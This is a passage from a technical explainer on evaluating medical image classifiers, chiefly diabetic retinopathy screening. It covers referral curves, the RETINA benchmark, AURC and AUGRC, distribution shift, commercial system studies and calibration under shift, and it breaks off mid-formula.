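Net benefit and the earlier metrics are calculated for a model that gives an answer for every patient. Under *selective prediction*, the model decides only the cases where its confidence is high, and a human expert handles the rest. The *referral rate* is the share of cases that go to the expert, and the *coverage* is the share the model keeps. The 2017 dropout study and the 2019 benchmark by Filos and colleagues both used this set-up.

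In eye screening, "referral" can also mean sending a patient with signs of disease to an ophthalmologist. The referral rate here is the share of images that an expert has to read because the model is unsure of them, whether or not it predicts disease.

### Drawing the curve and reading it

To draw a referral curve, researchers sort the test images by an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the average prediction, and measure the model's accuracy on the remaining images after setting aside the most uncertain 10%, then 20%, and so on. They use the same predictions at every step and change only which images they score.

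Here is an invented curve for a clinic that takes 1,000 photographs a week.

| Referral rate | Images the model keeps | Wrong automatic decisions | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 68 | 92.4% |
| 20% | 800 | 44 | 94.5% |
| 30% | 700 | 28 | 96.0% |
| 40% | 600 | 18 | 97.0% |

To reach 96% accuracy on its automatic decisions, a clinic needs enough expert time for 300 images a week. If its experts can read only 200, it can expect 94.5%.

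Referring the first 100 images to an expert prevents 32 wrong decisions, about one for every three images read. Raising the referral rate from 30% to 40% prevents only 10 more, or one for every ten images. A manager can weigh the extra reading against the consequences of a wrong decision, much as net benefit weighs false alarms against missed cases.

Raising the referral rate can lower accuracy on the remaining images, because the model may refer images it got right and keep ones it got wrong. But a higher referral rate can't increase the number of wrong automatic decisions, because it only removes images from the set the model handles.

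### The RETINA Benchmark

Band and colleagues built the RETINA Benchmark from the American and Indian photographs described earlier, and first presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

| | US images (EyePACS) | Indian images (APTOS) |
|---|---|---|
| For training | 35,126 | none |
| For tuning | 10,906 | 733 |
| For testing | 42,670 | 2,929 |
| No retinopathy | 73.7% | 49.3% |
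| Mild | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Moderate | 14.8% | 27.3% |
| Severe or proliferative | 4.6% | 13.4% |

Referable disease is therefore about twice as common in the Indian set. The Indian images are also noisier, with visible artefacts from different cameras.

The benchmark compares an ordinary network with five Bayesian methods, all using the same 50-layer architecture. Two of these, Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference, appeared in the 2019 benchmark. Radial variational inference changes how mean-field inference samples its weights, to make training less noisy. The rank-1 method puts probability distributions on only a small set of multipliers for the weights, which takes fewer computing resources. Function-space variational inference works with a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. Band and colleagues also combined three networks of each kind into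 an ensemble, for twelve entries in total. The ensemble of ordinary networks is the deep ensemble. For each method, the researchers tried at least 32 settings and retrained with the best setting using six seeds.

### Disease worse than any in training

In the *severity shift* task, the networks train only on images with no, mild or moderate retinopathy and are then tested on 3,524 images of severe and proliferative disease. This is realistic because images of advanced disease are scarce. Every test image shows referable disease, so accuracy equals sensitivity, and AUC can't be calculated because it also requires images without referable disease.

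| Method | Nothing referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Radial variational inference | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

Band and colleagues conclude that the methods cope reasonably well, partly because AUC rises when the severe images are added to the ordinary test images (from 82.0% to 86.3% for the ordinary network). That rise is weak evidence because severe disease looks less like a healthy eye than moderate disease does, so adding severe cases makes the test easier. Yet the ordinary network missed a quarter of the severe cases when it had to decide all of them.

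The accuracies after referral are more encouraging, except for the radial method, but they come from sorting the severe images separately. In a clinic, they would be sorted together with all the other images. The dropout network was more uncertain about a random severe image than about a random image of the familiar grades only 34.9% of the time. If an expert read half of all the images, they would probably see fewer than half of the severe ones, and the network would decide more severe cases alone than the table suggests. Some of those decisions could be dangerous. Band and colleagues found that the ordinary, rank-1 and mean-field networks were confident in many of their mistakes on severe images, so those mistakes would not be referred to an expert.

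### From American to Indian images

In the *country shift* task, the networks train on the American images and face the Indian ones. These are the results for the ordinary network, with AUC in per cent:

| | Nothing referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, US images | 87.4% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| AUC, Indian images | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy, US images | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
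| Accuracy, Indian images | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |

Without referral, the network seems to do better on the Indian images than on the American ones, with an AUC almost five points higher. Essentially every method meets the NHS minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian images, but only the dropout networks meet it on the American ones. A purchaser who looked only at ROC curves would conclude that the network had transferred well to India.

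With 70% of the Indian images referred, the method's AUC on the remainder is close to 0.5, which is chance level. AUC also falls for most of the other methods, and nine of the twelve score lower with half the images referred than with none. Band and colleagues conclude that most methods fail this task and that referring images by these methods' uncertainty estimates is no better than referring them at random.

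Accuracy doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Random referral would leave it unchanged on average, and with half the Indian images referred it rises for all twelve methods, by less than half a point for the weakest and by eight points or more for three of them. It does confirm that the ordinary network's uncertainty is far less useful in India. From the reported accuracies, one can calculate what share of a network's errors reach the expert when half the images do:

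| Method | AUC in India, nothing referred | AUC in India, half referred | Errors reaching the expert, US | Errors reaching the expert, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.2% | 80.1% | 82% | 55% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1% | 86.8% | 87% | 52% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2% | 91.2% | 86% | 70% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 93.2% | 94.9% | 81% | 76% |

Random referral would send the expert 50% of the errors. On American images, the ensemble of dropout networks is the best of the twelve entries at every referral rate in the benchmark's main table, but on Indian images it barely beats random referral. It leaves about 6 wrong automatic decisions per 100 Indian images, against about 3 for the mean-field ensemble. Choosing between the two by AUC without referral, on either country's images, would favor the dropout ensemble, despite its twice as many undetected errors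 in this workflow.

### How referral changes what AUC measures

AUC compares diseased patients with healthy ones, and referral changes which patients are left to compare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people, 400 of them diseased, one of three probabilities:

| Predicted probability | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 270 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 70 | 510 |

With no referrals and a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 84% and the AUC is 0.87. The model is most certain about the 300 people at 0.99, so at a referral rate of 70% it keeps them and refers the rest to the expert. Accuracy on the kept cases is 90%, compared with the 84% that random referral would give. But all 300 have the same score, so the AUC falls to 0.5. The AUC was high before referral because most of the pairs it counted compared a diseased person at 0.99 with a healthy person at 0.10, and those healthy people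 have all been referred.

A falling AUC therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty is useless. The 90% accuracy also doesn't prove that the model is good at telling ill people from healthy ones among those it keeps, because it calls them all ill and 90% of them are.

Something like this probably happened with the Indian images. The benchmark also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. For a model that ranks at random, this area is about equal to the share of diseased cases. On the Indian images, the ordinary network's area is 89.7% with nothing referred and averages 92.3% over all referral rates. With an AUC near 55%, that average would have been far lower if the kept images had been mostly of healthy eyes. So the network most likely kept mainly diseased eyes that it was nearly certain about, along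 with some healthy eyes that it wrongly called diseased with similar certainty.

False alarms like these are fairly mild errors. If the group were mostly healthy and the errors were reversed, the same accuracy and AUC would mean missed disease. To tell these situations apart, a clinic needs either the sensitivity and specificity among the kept cases or the number of missed patients, but RETINA's tables include neither.

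Band and colleagues checked whether the higher prevalence in India could explain the results. They drew 10,000 images from the Indian set, matching the American proportions of each grade, and repeated the analysis. AUC after referral was slightly better but still much worse than on American images, so they attribute the problem to other differences, such as cameras or patients. The check rules out the overall mix of grades as the full explanation, but it doesn't remove the effect in the example above, because sorting by confidence changes the mix again.

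### Whether other metrics gave a warning

AUC without referral did not reveal the problem in India, but two other standard research metrics did. The log-likelihood was worse on the Indian images than on the American ones for all twelve entries. The ECE of the dropout ensemble rose from 0.02 to 0.09, while that of the mean-field ensemble stayed at 0.06. The mean-field and rank-1 ensembles had the lowest ECE in India and also the highest accuracy after half the images were referred, so selecting entries by this benchmark metric would have worked in this case.

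ECE would have been less helpful further down the list. In India, a single mean-field network and the ordinary network both had an ECE of 0.13, but with half the images referred, the mean-field network was 92.1% accurate and the ordinary network 87.6%. ECE measures whether the probabilities are right, whereas a referral curve depends only on their order. In a yes-or-no task, temperature scaling can improve ECE a good deal without changing the referral curve, because the same predictions remain closest to 50%.

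The ranking of methods in India is not very stable either. In a second round, Band and colleagues used the 733 spare Indian images, together with American ones, to choose each method's settings, but not to train it. They scored the methods by accuracy on the Indian test images, averaged over all referral rates. The ensemble of radial networks went from last place (80.8%) to first (94.6%), and the rank-1 ensemble went from first to seventh. Changing how much the photographs were smoothed during preparation also raised the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%. A few hundred labelled images of its own patients may therefore help a hospital more than the published ranking.

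### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare many methods want to reduce each curve to one number. The most common choice is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which averages the error rate on the kept cases (the "risk") over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended AURC as the main metric for any method meant to catch a classifier's mistakes. They objected that separate research fields tested such methods with their own metrics and against their own sets of competing methods. One field scored only how well a method ranks errors below correct answers. By that score, the add-on ConfidNet beat dropout on CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, which left fewer errors to catch. AURC accounts for both effects, and dropout's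 was lower, and therefore better (0.067 against 0.073).

Another field tests how well a method recognizes unfamiliar images, regardless of whether the classifier gets them wrong. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for catching mistakes, and the results on RETINA's severity shift support them. The ensemble of radial networks was the best at recognizing severe disease as unfamiliar. It was more uncertain about a severe image than about a familiar one 79.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the dropout network. But when half the severe images were referred, the ensemble got only 58.0% of the rest right, while the dropout network got 99.5% right.

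Jaeger and colleagues then compared methods from all these fields on six image datasets, one of them medical, with several kinds of shift. No method from the literature consistently beat the simplest approach, which uses the probability of the predicted class as the confidence score. They also found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions become tied. For one accurate classifier, this rounding alone lowered the chance that a correct answer outranked an error from 95% to 86%, and to 69% with 16-bit numbers, even though the predictions stayed the same. A clinic that saved its model's outputs to two decimal places could lose the order of its most confident cases in the same way.

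Two years later, members of the same group withdrew the recommendation of AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that it gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Ten cases are enough to see the problem. Sort them from most to least confident and suppose three models make these errors:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
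|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1 and 10 | 5 and 6 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Accuracy on all ten cases | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a correct answer outranks an error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The AURC for X is the average of its error rates as cases are added from most to least confident. The most confident case is wrong, so the first rate is 100%. The rate falls to 1/2 with two cases kept, 1/3 with three, and so on down to 1/9 with nine, then rises to 2/10 with all ten. The average is 0.30. Nearly all of that comes from the error on the most confident case, because it counts in every rate and the early rates cover few cases.

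Z makes more errors than X and ranks them slightly worse, yet it has the better AURC. X and Y are equally accurate and rank their errors equally well, but X's AURC is twice Y's.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the wrong automatic decisions by all the cases, including those that go to the expert. They call the result the *generalized risk*, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC. For X, the generalized risk is 10% as long as the model keeps between one and nine cases, and 20% when it keeps all ten. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero when the model keeps nothing, gives an area of 0.10. So if every referral rate were equally likely, about one case in ten would end in a wrong automatic decision. There is also a direct formula. With *a* for the accuracy on all cases and *c* for the chance that a correct answer outranks an error,

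AUGRC = (1 − c) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

Raising either *a* or *c* always improves the score, which is not true of AURC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six real datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three confidence scores on five of the datasets. In one comparison on small photographs, AURC was better for the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. A handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, had worsened the other method's AURC. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure labeling mistakes.

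A patient whose image the model kept would want the ordinary error rate, since it applies to patients in that position, while a screening manager would want the generalized risk, which counts wrong automatic decisions per person screened. In the Indian results, the ordinary network's error rate on kept images rises from 12.4% to 14.6% as the referral rate goes from 50% to 70%. Over the same range, its wrong automatic decisions fall from about 6.2 to 4.4 per 100 images, only because it decides fewer of them.

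AUGRC is the better summary for ranking methods, but it still averages over referral rates that a clinic will mostly never use. Half of that range involves referring more than half the cases. Suppose the expert can read two of the ten cases above. Model X makes one wrong automatic decision, Y makes two and Z makes three, so X is the best choice, even though AURC ranks it last and AUGRC ties it with Y. If the expert can read six, Y makes none and X still makes one. Traub and colleagues accept that a fixed working point suits a specific application, and suggest a partial AUGRC when some referral rates are known to be irrelevant.

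### Experts who make mistakes

A referral curve covers only the images the model keeps. RETINA never scores the referred ones, and it is easy to read its curves as though the expert got them all right. The accuracy of the whole service is

coverage × accuracy on kept images + referral rate × expert's accuracy on referred images

On the American images, a single dropout network is 90.9% accurate with nothing referred and 97.4% accurate on the half it is most certain about. If a perfect expert handled the other half, combined accuracy would be 98.7%. If the expert were right on 90% of those images, it would be 93.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain would disappear. Referral improves accuracy only if the expert is right on more than 84.4% of the referred images, which is the network's own accuracy on them.

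An expert's average accuracy on ordinary images is probably too high to use in this calculation, because blurred photographs and eyes on the border between mild and moderate disease are hard for people as well as for networks. The formula should use expert accuracy measured on the referred images, in studies with real readers such as those from mammography programmes.

The reference diagnosis is also a problem because it is itself a grader's opinion. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of these labels are wrong. When an expert disagrees with the label on a borderline image, the expert may be right, but a test that treats the label as correct would count the expert's diagnosis as an error.

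### A cut-off fixed in advance

RETINA's scoring needs the whole test set at once, because nobody can pick out the most uncertain 20% of cases without seeing them all. A clinic sees patients one at a time and has to decide about each image as it arrives, so it fixes a cut-off in advance and refers every image whose uncertainty is at or above it. Band and colleagues also describe this as the workflow their benchmark represents. The two procedures match only while uncertainty scores for new patients have the same distribution as those for the test set.

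A cut-off chosen on American images would probably refer a smaller share of Indian ones. The ordinary network was more uncertain about a random Indian image than about a random American one only 37.6% of the time, even though the Indian images came from unfamiliar cameras. For ten of the twelve entries, the figure was below 50%. If the uncertainty scores in each country followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that refers 20% of American images would refer roughly 10% of Indian ones. Band and colleagues did not test a fixed cut-off, so the real figure could be quite different.

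A falling referral rate can mislead. For example, a hypothetical clinic sets its cut-off so that experts read 200 of every 1,000 images, then opens a second site with a different camera.

| Per 1,000 images | First site | Second site, same cut-off | Second site, cut-off reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images referred | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Accuracy on kept images | 93.8% | 88.6% | 89.4% |

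With the old cut-off, the experts at the second site receive fewer images, but the number of wrong automatic decisions doubles. Blurrier pictures from a different camera could instead result in far more referrals than the experts can read. Recalibrating the model can also change the referral rate. Temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order but changes their uncertainty scores, so the referral rate will change if a clinic updates the temperature and keeps the old cut-off.

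The clinic can reset the cut-off without any diagnoses, by finding the value that would have referred 20% of the second site's recent images. That makes the workload predictable again, provided the patients and the camera stay the same. It improves accuracy only a little in this example, because the model is confident about many of the second site's images that it gets wrong. The clinic would need experts to read a sample of the images the model had kept to find out that accuracy there is 89.4%, rather than 93.8% as at the first site.

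## Performance under distribution shift

When a model is used at a new hospital, the cameras, disease prevalence, patients, and grading rules may all differ. These are all distribution shifts, but they affect different metrics and require different corrections. RETINA's American-to-Indian comparison mixed several of them.

### Prevalence, patients, cameras and labels

This comparison reuses the 1,000 people from the retinopathy example and assumes the model's probabilities are correct at the original clinic: 75% in the top band, 29% in the middle and 4.5% at the bottom. The clinic refers everyone at 20% or above. The other columns show invented hospitals that each differ from the original clinic in one respect.

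| | Original | Rarer disease | More borderline patients | Poorer camera | Mild disease counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 85% | 88% | 70% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| Positive predictive value | 52% | 18% | 40% | 47% | 64% |

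*Prevalence shift* means that disease becomes rarer or more common, while ill and healthy people each look the same as before. AUC, sensitivity and specificity don't change, but the model now predicts about 138 cases per 1,000 people when there are only 50, and most of its alarms are false. Multiplying everyone's odds by the new odds of disease divided by the old, here (1/19) / (1/4), or 4/19, corrects the predictions. In the top band the odds fall from 3 to 0.63, a probability of 39%, which matches the rate in that band at the new hospital. Logistic recalibration can make this correction through its shift term, which temperature scaling lacks.

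A change in *patient mix* can lower AUC while leaving calibration intact. The third column has twice as many people in the middle band, each still with a 29% risk, and these borderline patients are harder to separate. Recalibration can't help because the probabilities are already right. Calibration holds only if people with the same prediction have the same risk as before. It would fail if, for example, the new patients had lived with diabetes for longer and the model couldn't detect that from a photograph.

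*Acquisition shift* is a change in how the hospital takes the images. In the fourth column, a poorer camera hides the damage in 30 patients, who drop from the top band to the bottom. In real hospitals, acquisition shift can lower or raise AUC. A better camera, for example, might raise it.

*Labelling shift* is a change in the reference diagnosis. In the last column, graders count mild retinopathy as referable, which adds 100 people to the diseased group. Measured sensitivity falls by 15 points, even though the patients, photographs and predictions are the same as at the original clinic.

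The last two hospitals have the same sensitivity and nearly the same AUC, but one needs a better camera or a retrained model, while the other needs to decide what it wants to detect. A hospital can find out which problem it has by regrading a sample of images under the original rule or by photographing some patients with both cameras.

*Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (Khan, Bernatz and colleagues, 2025) tested how a change of MRI protocol affects a classifier by scanning four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions under five protocols. Researchers can rarely vary the protocol alone with real patients. The classifier had to identify each item from measurements of its shape and texture. When it used all 107 measurements, its F1 score fell to 0.29 on a protocol that was not in its training data. When it used only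 the eight measurements that earlier work had found stable across protocols, F1 stayed above 0.86. The same 16 items were used for training and testing, so the experiment isolates the effect of the protocol well, but its conditions are very different from those in a hospital.

Knowing the effects of each type of shift also helps to interpret results when several occur together. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models of kidney disease on data from 400 patients in India and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. AUC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58. Prevalence also fell, from 62.5% to 23.7%, but a pure prevalence shift doesn't change AUC, so the drop in AUC had other causes. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, which Eniolade filled with typical values from the Indian data, and the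 Boston patients were diagnosed using a cut-off on a single measure of kidney function. One model's ECE reached 0.761, almost exactly the share of Boston patients without the disease. A model would have this ECE if it were nearly certain that every patient was ill. Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test rather than external validation.

### Corruption error, worst groups and unfamiliar inputs

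The best-known research measure of robustness comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They took the test photographs of ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday images, and damaged them by software in 15 ways, including blur, noise, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For one type of damage,

corruption error = model's error rates summed over five severities / AlexNet's error rates summed over the same five

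where AlexNet is a network from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick. The headline score is the average over all 15 types, and lower is better. A *relative* version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so that it measures only the deterioration.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank models differently. Suppose the baseline model is wrong on 40% of clean images and 80% of blurred ones, model P on 24% and 60%, and model Q on 30% and 62%. P has the better corruption error (75% against 77.5%), but Q has the better relative corruption error (80% against 90%) because its error rate rises less when images are blurred. A clinic that has to work with blurred images should prefer P because it makes fewer mistakes on them.

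ImageNet-C simulates only acquisition shift, not changes in prevalence, patient population or labels. Its average score gives fog and blur equal weight, even though retinal cameras are not used in fog.

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collects real shifts, such as testing on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Several of its tasks use *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among groups defined in advance. This is closer to what a health service needs, since a required standard usually has to hold everywhere. But the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. If a model is exactly 90% accurate in each of ten groups and researchers test 50 people per group, the worst measured accuracy will average about 83%. A group that comes out worst in a small test may therefore be no worse than the others, and needs to be tested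 again with new patients.

Out-of-distribution detection is the separate task of identifying inputs of a kind the model never trained on. The method gives each input an unfamiliarity score, and researchers report the AUC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or the share of familiar inputs the method flags when it is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Neither figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but that frequency matters a great deal in use. If 20 of every 1,000 uploads to a retinopathy service are not retinal photographs, and the detector flags 20% of the retinal photographs and 95% of the other images, staff must review 215 flagged images to find 19 that don't belong. A method can also be good at recognizing unfamiliar disease but poor at catching wrong diagnoses, as results on RETINA's severity task showed.

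*External validation* tests the finished model, including its threshold, on people from another place, time or setting. It measures sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, preferably broken down by site, device and patient subgroup. The test covers the combination of shifts a hospital will face, including ones nobody thought to simulate. However, it requires reliable diagnoses and doesn't identify the cause of a poor result. Corruption error requires only computing time and anyone can repeat the measurement, so it is more useful while a team is still designing a model.

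### Seven systems on veterans' photographs

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, invited 23 companies to test their products on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 US veterans. Five companies took part and submitted seven systems, each of which had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. Each company sent a workstation with locked software, and none had used any of the images to build its systems.

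Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original grades from staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA refers patients with any retinopathy, even mild, and the study also counted unreadable images as a reason for referral. The companies knew the threshold in advance, but these figures still aren't comparable with those from the IDx-DR trial, which counted only disease worse than mild and excluded unusable images.

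The images came from Seattle and Atlanta, and the predictive values differed sharply between the two.

| | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Unreadable pictures | 16.2% | 2.5% |
| Proliferative disease | 0.10% | 1.47% |
| Positive predictive value | 42% to 63% | 25% to 39% |
| Negative predictive value | 78% to 91% | 91% to 98% |

Seattle and Atlanta had about the same amount of eye disease, although the last two rows alone could suggest that Seattle had far more. Atlanta's staff routinely dilated patients' pupils and Seattle's didn't, which probably explains most of the unreadable pictures. The study counted those pictures as positive cases along with retinopathy, which turned an acquisition shift into a prevalence shift. The referable share was 30% in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta. A system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at both sites would have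 positive predictive values of 63% and 41%, so the difference in prevalence could account for most of the observed gap.

To compare the systems with people, specialists regraded 735 of the screening visits without seeing the original grades. Against this stricter reference, the VA's own graders had 82% sensitivity and 84% specificity. Two systems had higher sensitivity (93%) but lower specificity than the graders. System G, with 80% sensitivity and 81% specificity, was the only system not significantly worse than the graders on either measure. One system missed 11 of 43 patients with proliferative disease, while the VA graders missed none.

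The study's confidence intervals look much too narrow. The interval for system G's sensitivity, 79.0% to 81.9%, is one standard error on either side of the estimate, calculated as if all 735 visits had been referable. The reported percentages fit 343 referable visits, for which the usual 95% interval is about 76% to 84%. This doesn't affect the tests comparing systems with graders, because they used a paired method.

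Lee and colleagues also calculated a metric that no research benchmark would contain, the price at which each system would pay for itself:

value per visit = 10 minutes × grader's salary per minute × share of visits the system does not refer

The formula gave a figure of between $15 and $18 for work that ophthalmologists would otherwise do. It makes no deduction for missed disease, so a system that referred nobody would score highest. The figure was therefore calculated only for the three systems that had matched the human graders' sensitivity for moderate or worse disease.

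### Eight systems in a London screening programme

A larger comparison followed in 2025. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *Lancet Digital Health*) tested eight systems on 201,438 screening visits from North East London, 12% of which showed referable disease. Unlike the VA study, it named the products.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged | Positive predictive value |
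|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 73.5% | 16.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 48.5% | 26.1% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 39.9% | 64.9% | 18.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 49.8% | 22.1% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 22.8% | 47.0% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 32.7% | 32.7% |

Only Remidio meets both NHS thresholds, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The specificity threshold is less relevant here because it is meant to limit unnecessary hospital visits, and in the workflow Rudnicka and colleagues had in mind, flagged images only go to a human grader. High sensitivity therefore justifies many false alarms, but not an unlimited number. Per 10,000 visits, NEC finds about 6 more cases than EyeArt and sends graders about 2,500 more sets of images, or roughly 400 per extra case.

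The gaps in overall sensitivity come mostly from people with mild retinopathy and signs of damage at the centre of the retina. All eight systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative cases. A purchaser who looked only at overall sensitivity would overestimate how much the systems differ in safety.

Subgroup results show how a system would perform in a programme with different patients. MONA's sensitivity was 90% in people under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over, so it would fall further below the 85% mark in an older population. False alarm rates also differed by ethnicity, but the direction depended on the product. Among patients without referable disease, DRISTi raised false alarms for 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients, while EyeArt did so for 36% and 48%, respectively.

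DRISTi was also more sensitive in White patients (91%, against 84% in Black patients). When sensitivity and false alarms rise together, scores have probably shifted relative to a fixed threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, DRISTi's AUC would be about 0.81 in White patients and 0.82 in Black patients. A fairness check based on AUC would therefore find almost no difference between the groups, even though the system misses 16% of referable cases in Black patients and 9% in White patients.

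Eyenuk, Retmarker and the OphtAI system took part in both studies. Outsiders can't check whether the products ranked in the same order in both health services, because the VA study was bound by an agreement not to reveal which company's system was which.

### Calibration rankings before and after a shift

The research benchmark *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the ranking of calibration methods holds under distribution shift. It covers vision-language models, which learn to match images with written descriptions, and uses them to grade retinopathy or classify tissue slides or chest X-rays. It adapts each model to a medical dataset using a few labelled images, applies seven calibration methods (including one that does nothing extra), and ranks them by ECE. It then repeats the ranking on datasets from elsewhere.

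Kendall's rank correlation compares two such rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is fully reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Over 30 comparisons, the mean was −0.06 and the median −0.048. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so a correlation of −0.048, or −1/21, means that ten pairs kept their order and eleven swapped. Seventeen of the 30 correlations were negative, and none showed that the ranking was significantly preserved.

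The lack of significant results is weak evidence by itself. With only seven methods, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 18 of the 21 pairs to keep their order, so even a ranking that transferred fairly well would usually not reach significance. The average is more persuasive, because it would be well above zero if rankings generally carried over. However, the 30 comparisons aren't independent, since 24 of them start from the same set of retinal photographs.

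Some of the reshuffling must be noise. For one model, the average ECE was 4.44% with no calibration method and 4.45% with a method called MBLS, but a rank correlation ignores how small that gap is. Retraining with a different random seed also typically changed ECE by a quarter of a point to 2.5 points, depending on the model. If the original ranking is partly due to chance, it can't transfer well even to another sample from the same hospital. A hospital has no more reason to trust a noisy ranking than one that is specific to the original data, but better benchmarks could fix the noise.

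Other reversals were too large for noise. These are average results for one model on retinal photographs:

| Method | ECE, original setting | ECE, after shift | Accuracy after shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration method | 4.4% | 33.7% | 33% |
| Scores held to their range before adaptation | 26.5% | 15.8% | 39% |
| MCM, the benchmark's own method | 3.4% | 20.1% | 33% |

The second method had by far the worst ECE before the shift and the best after it, possibly because ECE can improve when a model becomes less accurate. Suppose a model is 60% confident in every answer and 80% of its answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.20. If accuracy falls to 60% at another hospital, ECE falls to zero because the model's original underconfidence happens to match its new accuracy. MCM had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings before the shift and in 4 of 12 after it.

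Rankings by maximum calibration error, and by a version of ECE with equal numbers of cases in each bin, sometimes transferred better, particularly when the second dataset was closely related to the first. Sharifdeen and colleagues therefore describe the transfer of rankings as weak and dependent on the metric. They also warn that their datasets differ in equipment, patients and prevalence all at once, so it is unclear which kind of shift is responsible.

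### Confidence on wrong answers

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two standard networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). They trained the networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. They then fitted a temperature on CheXpert images and used it unchanged on MIMIC-CXR.

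| | ResNet, pneumothorax | ResNet, effusion | DenseNet, pneumothorax | DenseNet, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, CheXpert | 0.914 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.926 |
| AUC, MIMIC-CXR | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.853 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.805 | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| Confidence on errors, before and after | 0.833, 0.864 | 0.721, 0.764 | 0.791, 0.819 | 0.702, 0.741 |
| ECE, before and after | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.100, 0.105 |
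| Brier score, before and after | 0.049, 0.050 | 0.182, 0.187 | 0.057, 0.057 | 0.159, 0.162 |

The rows with two values show results for the Boston images before and after temperature scaling. AUC fell by 7 to 13 points, and in three of the four columns the confidence intervals for the two hospitals don't overlap. Part of the fall may come from labelling, because radiologists labelled the CheXpert validation images, while software extracted the Boston labels from written reports.

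Zhang and colleagues put most weight on the fourth row. Temperature scaling barely changed ECE but raised the average confidence on wrong answers in all four cases, which they treat as a safety problem that ECE conceals. However, that result follows from the third row by algebra. For a yes-or-no finding with log odds z, the model's confidence in its answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−|z|))

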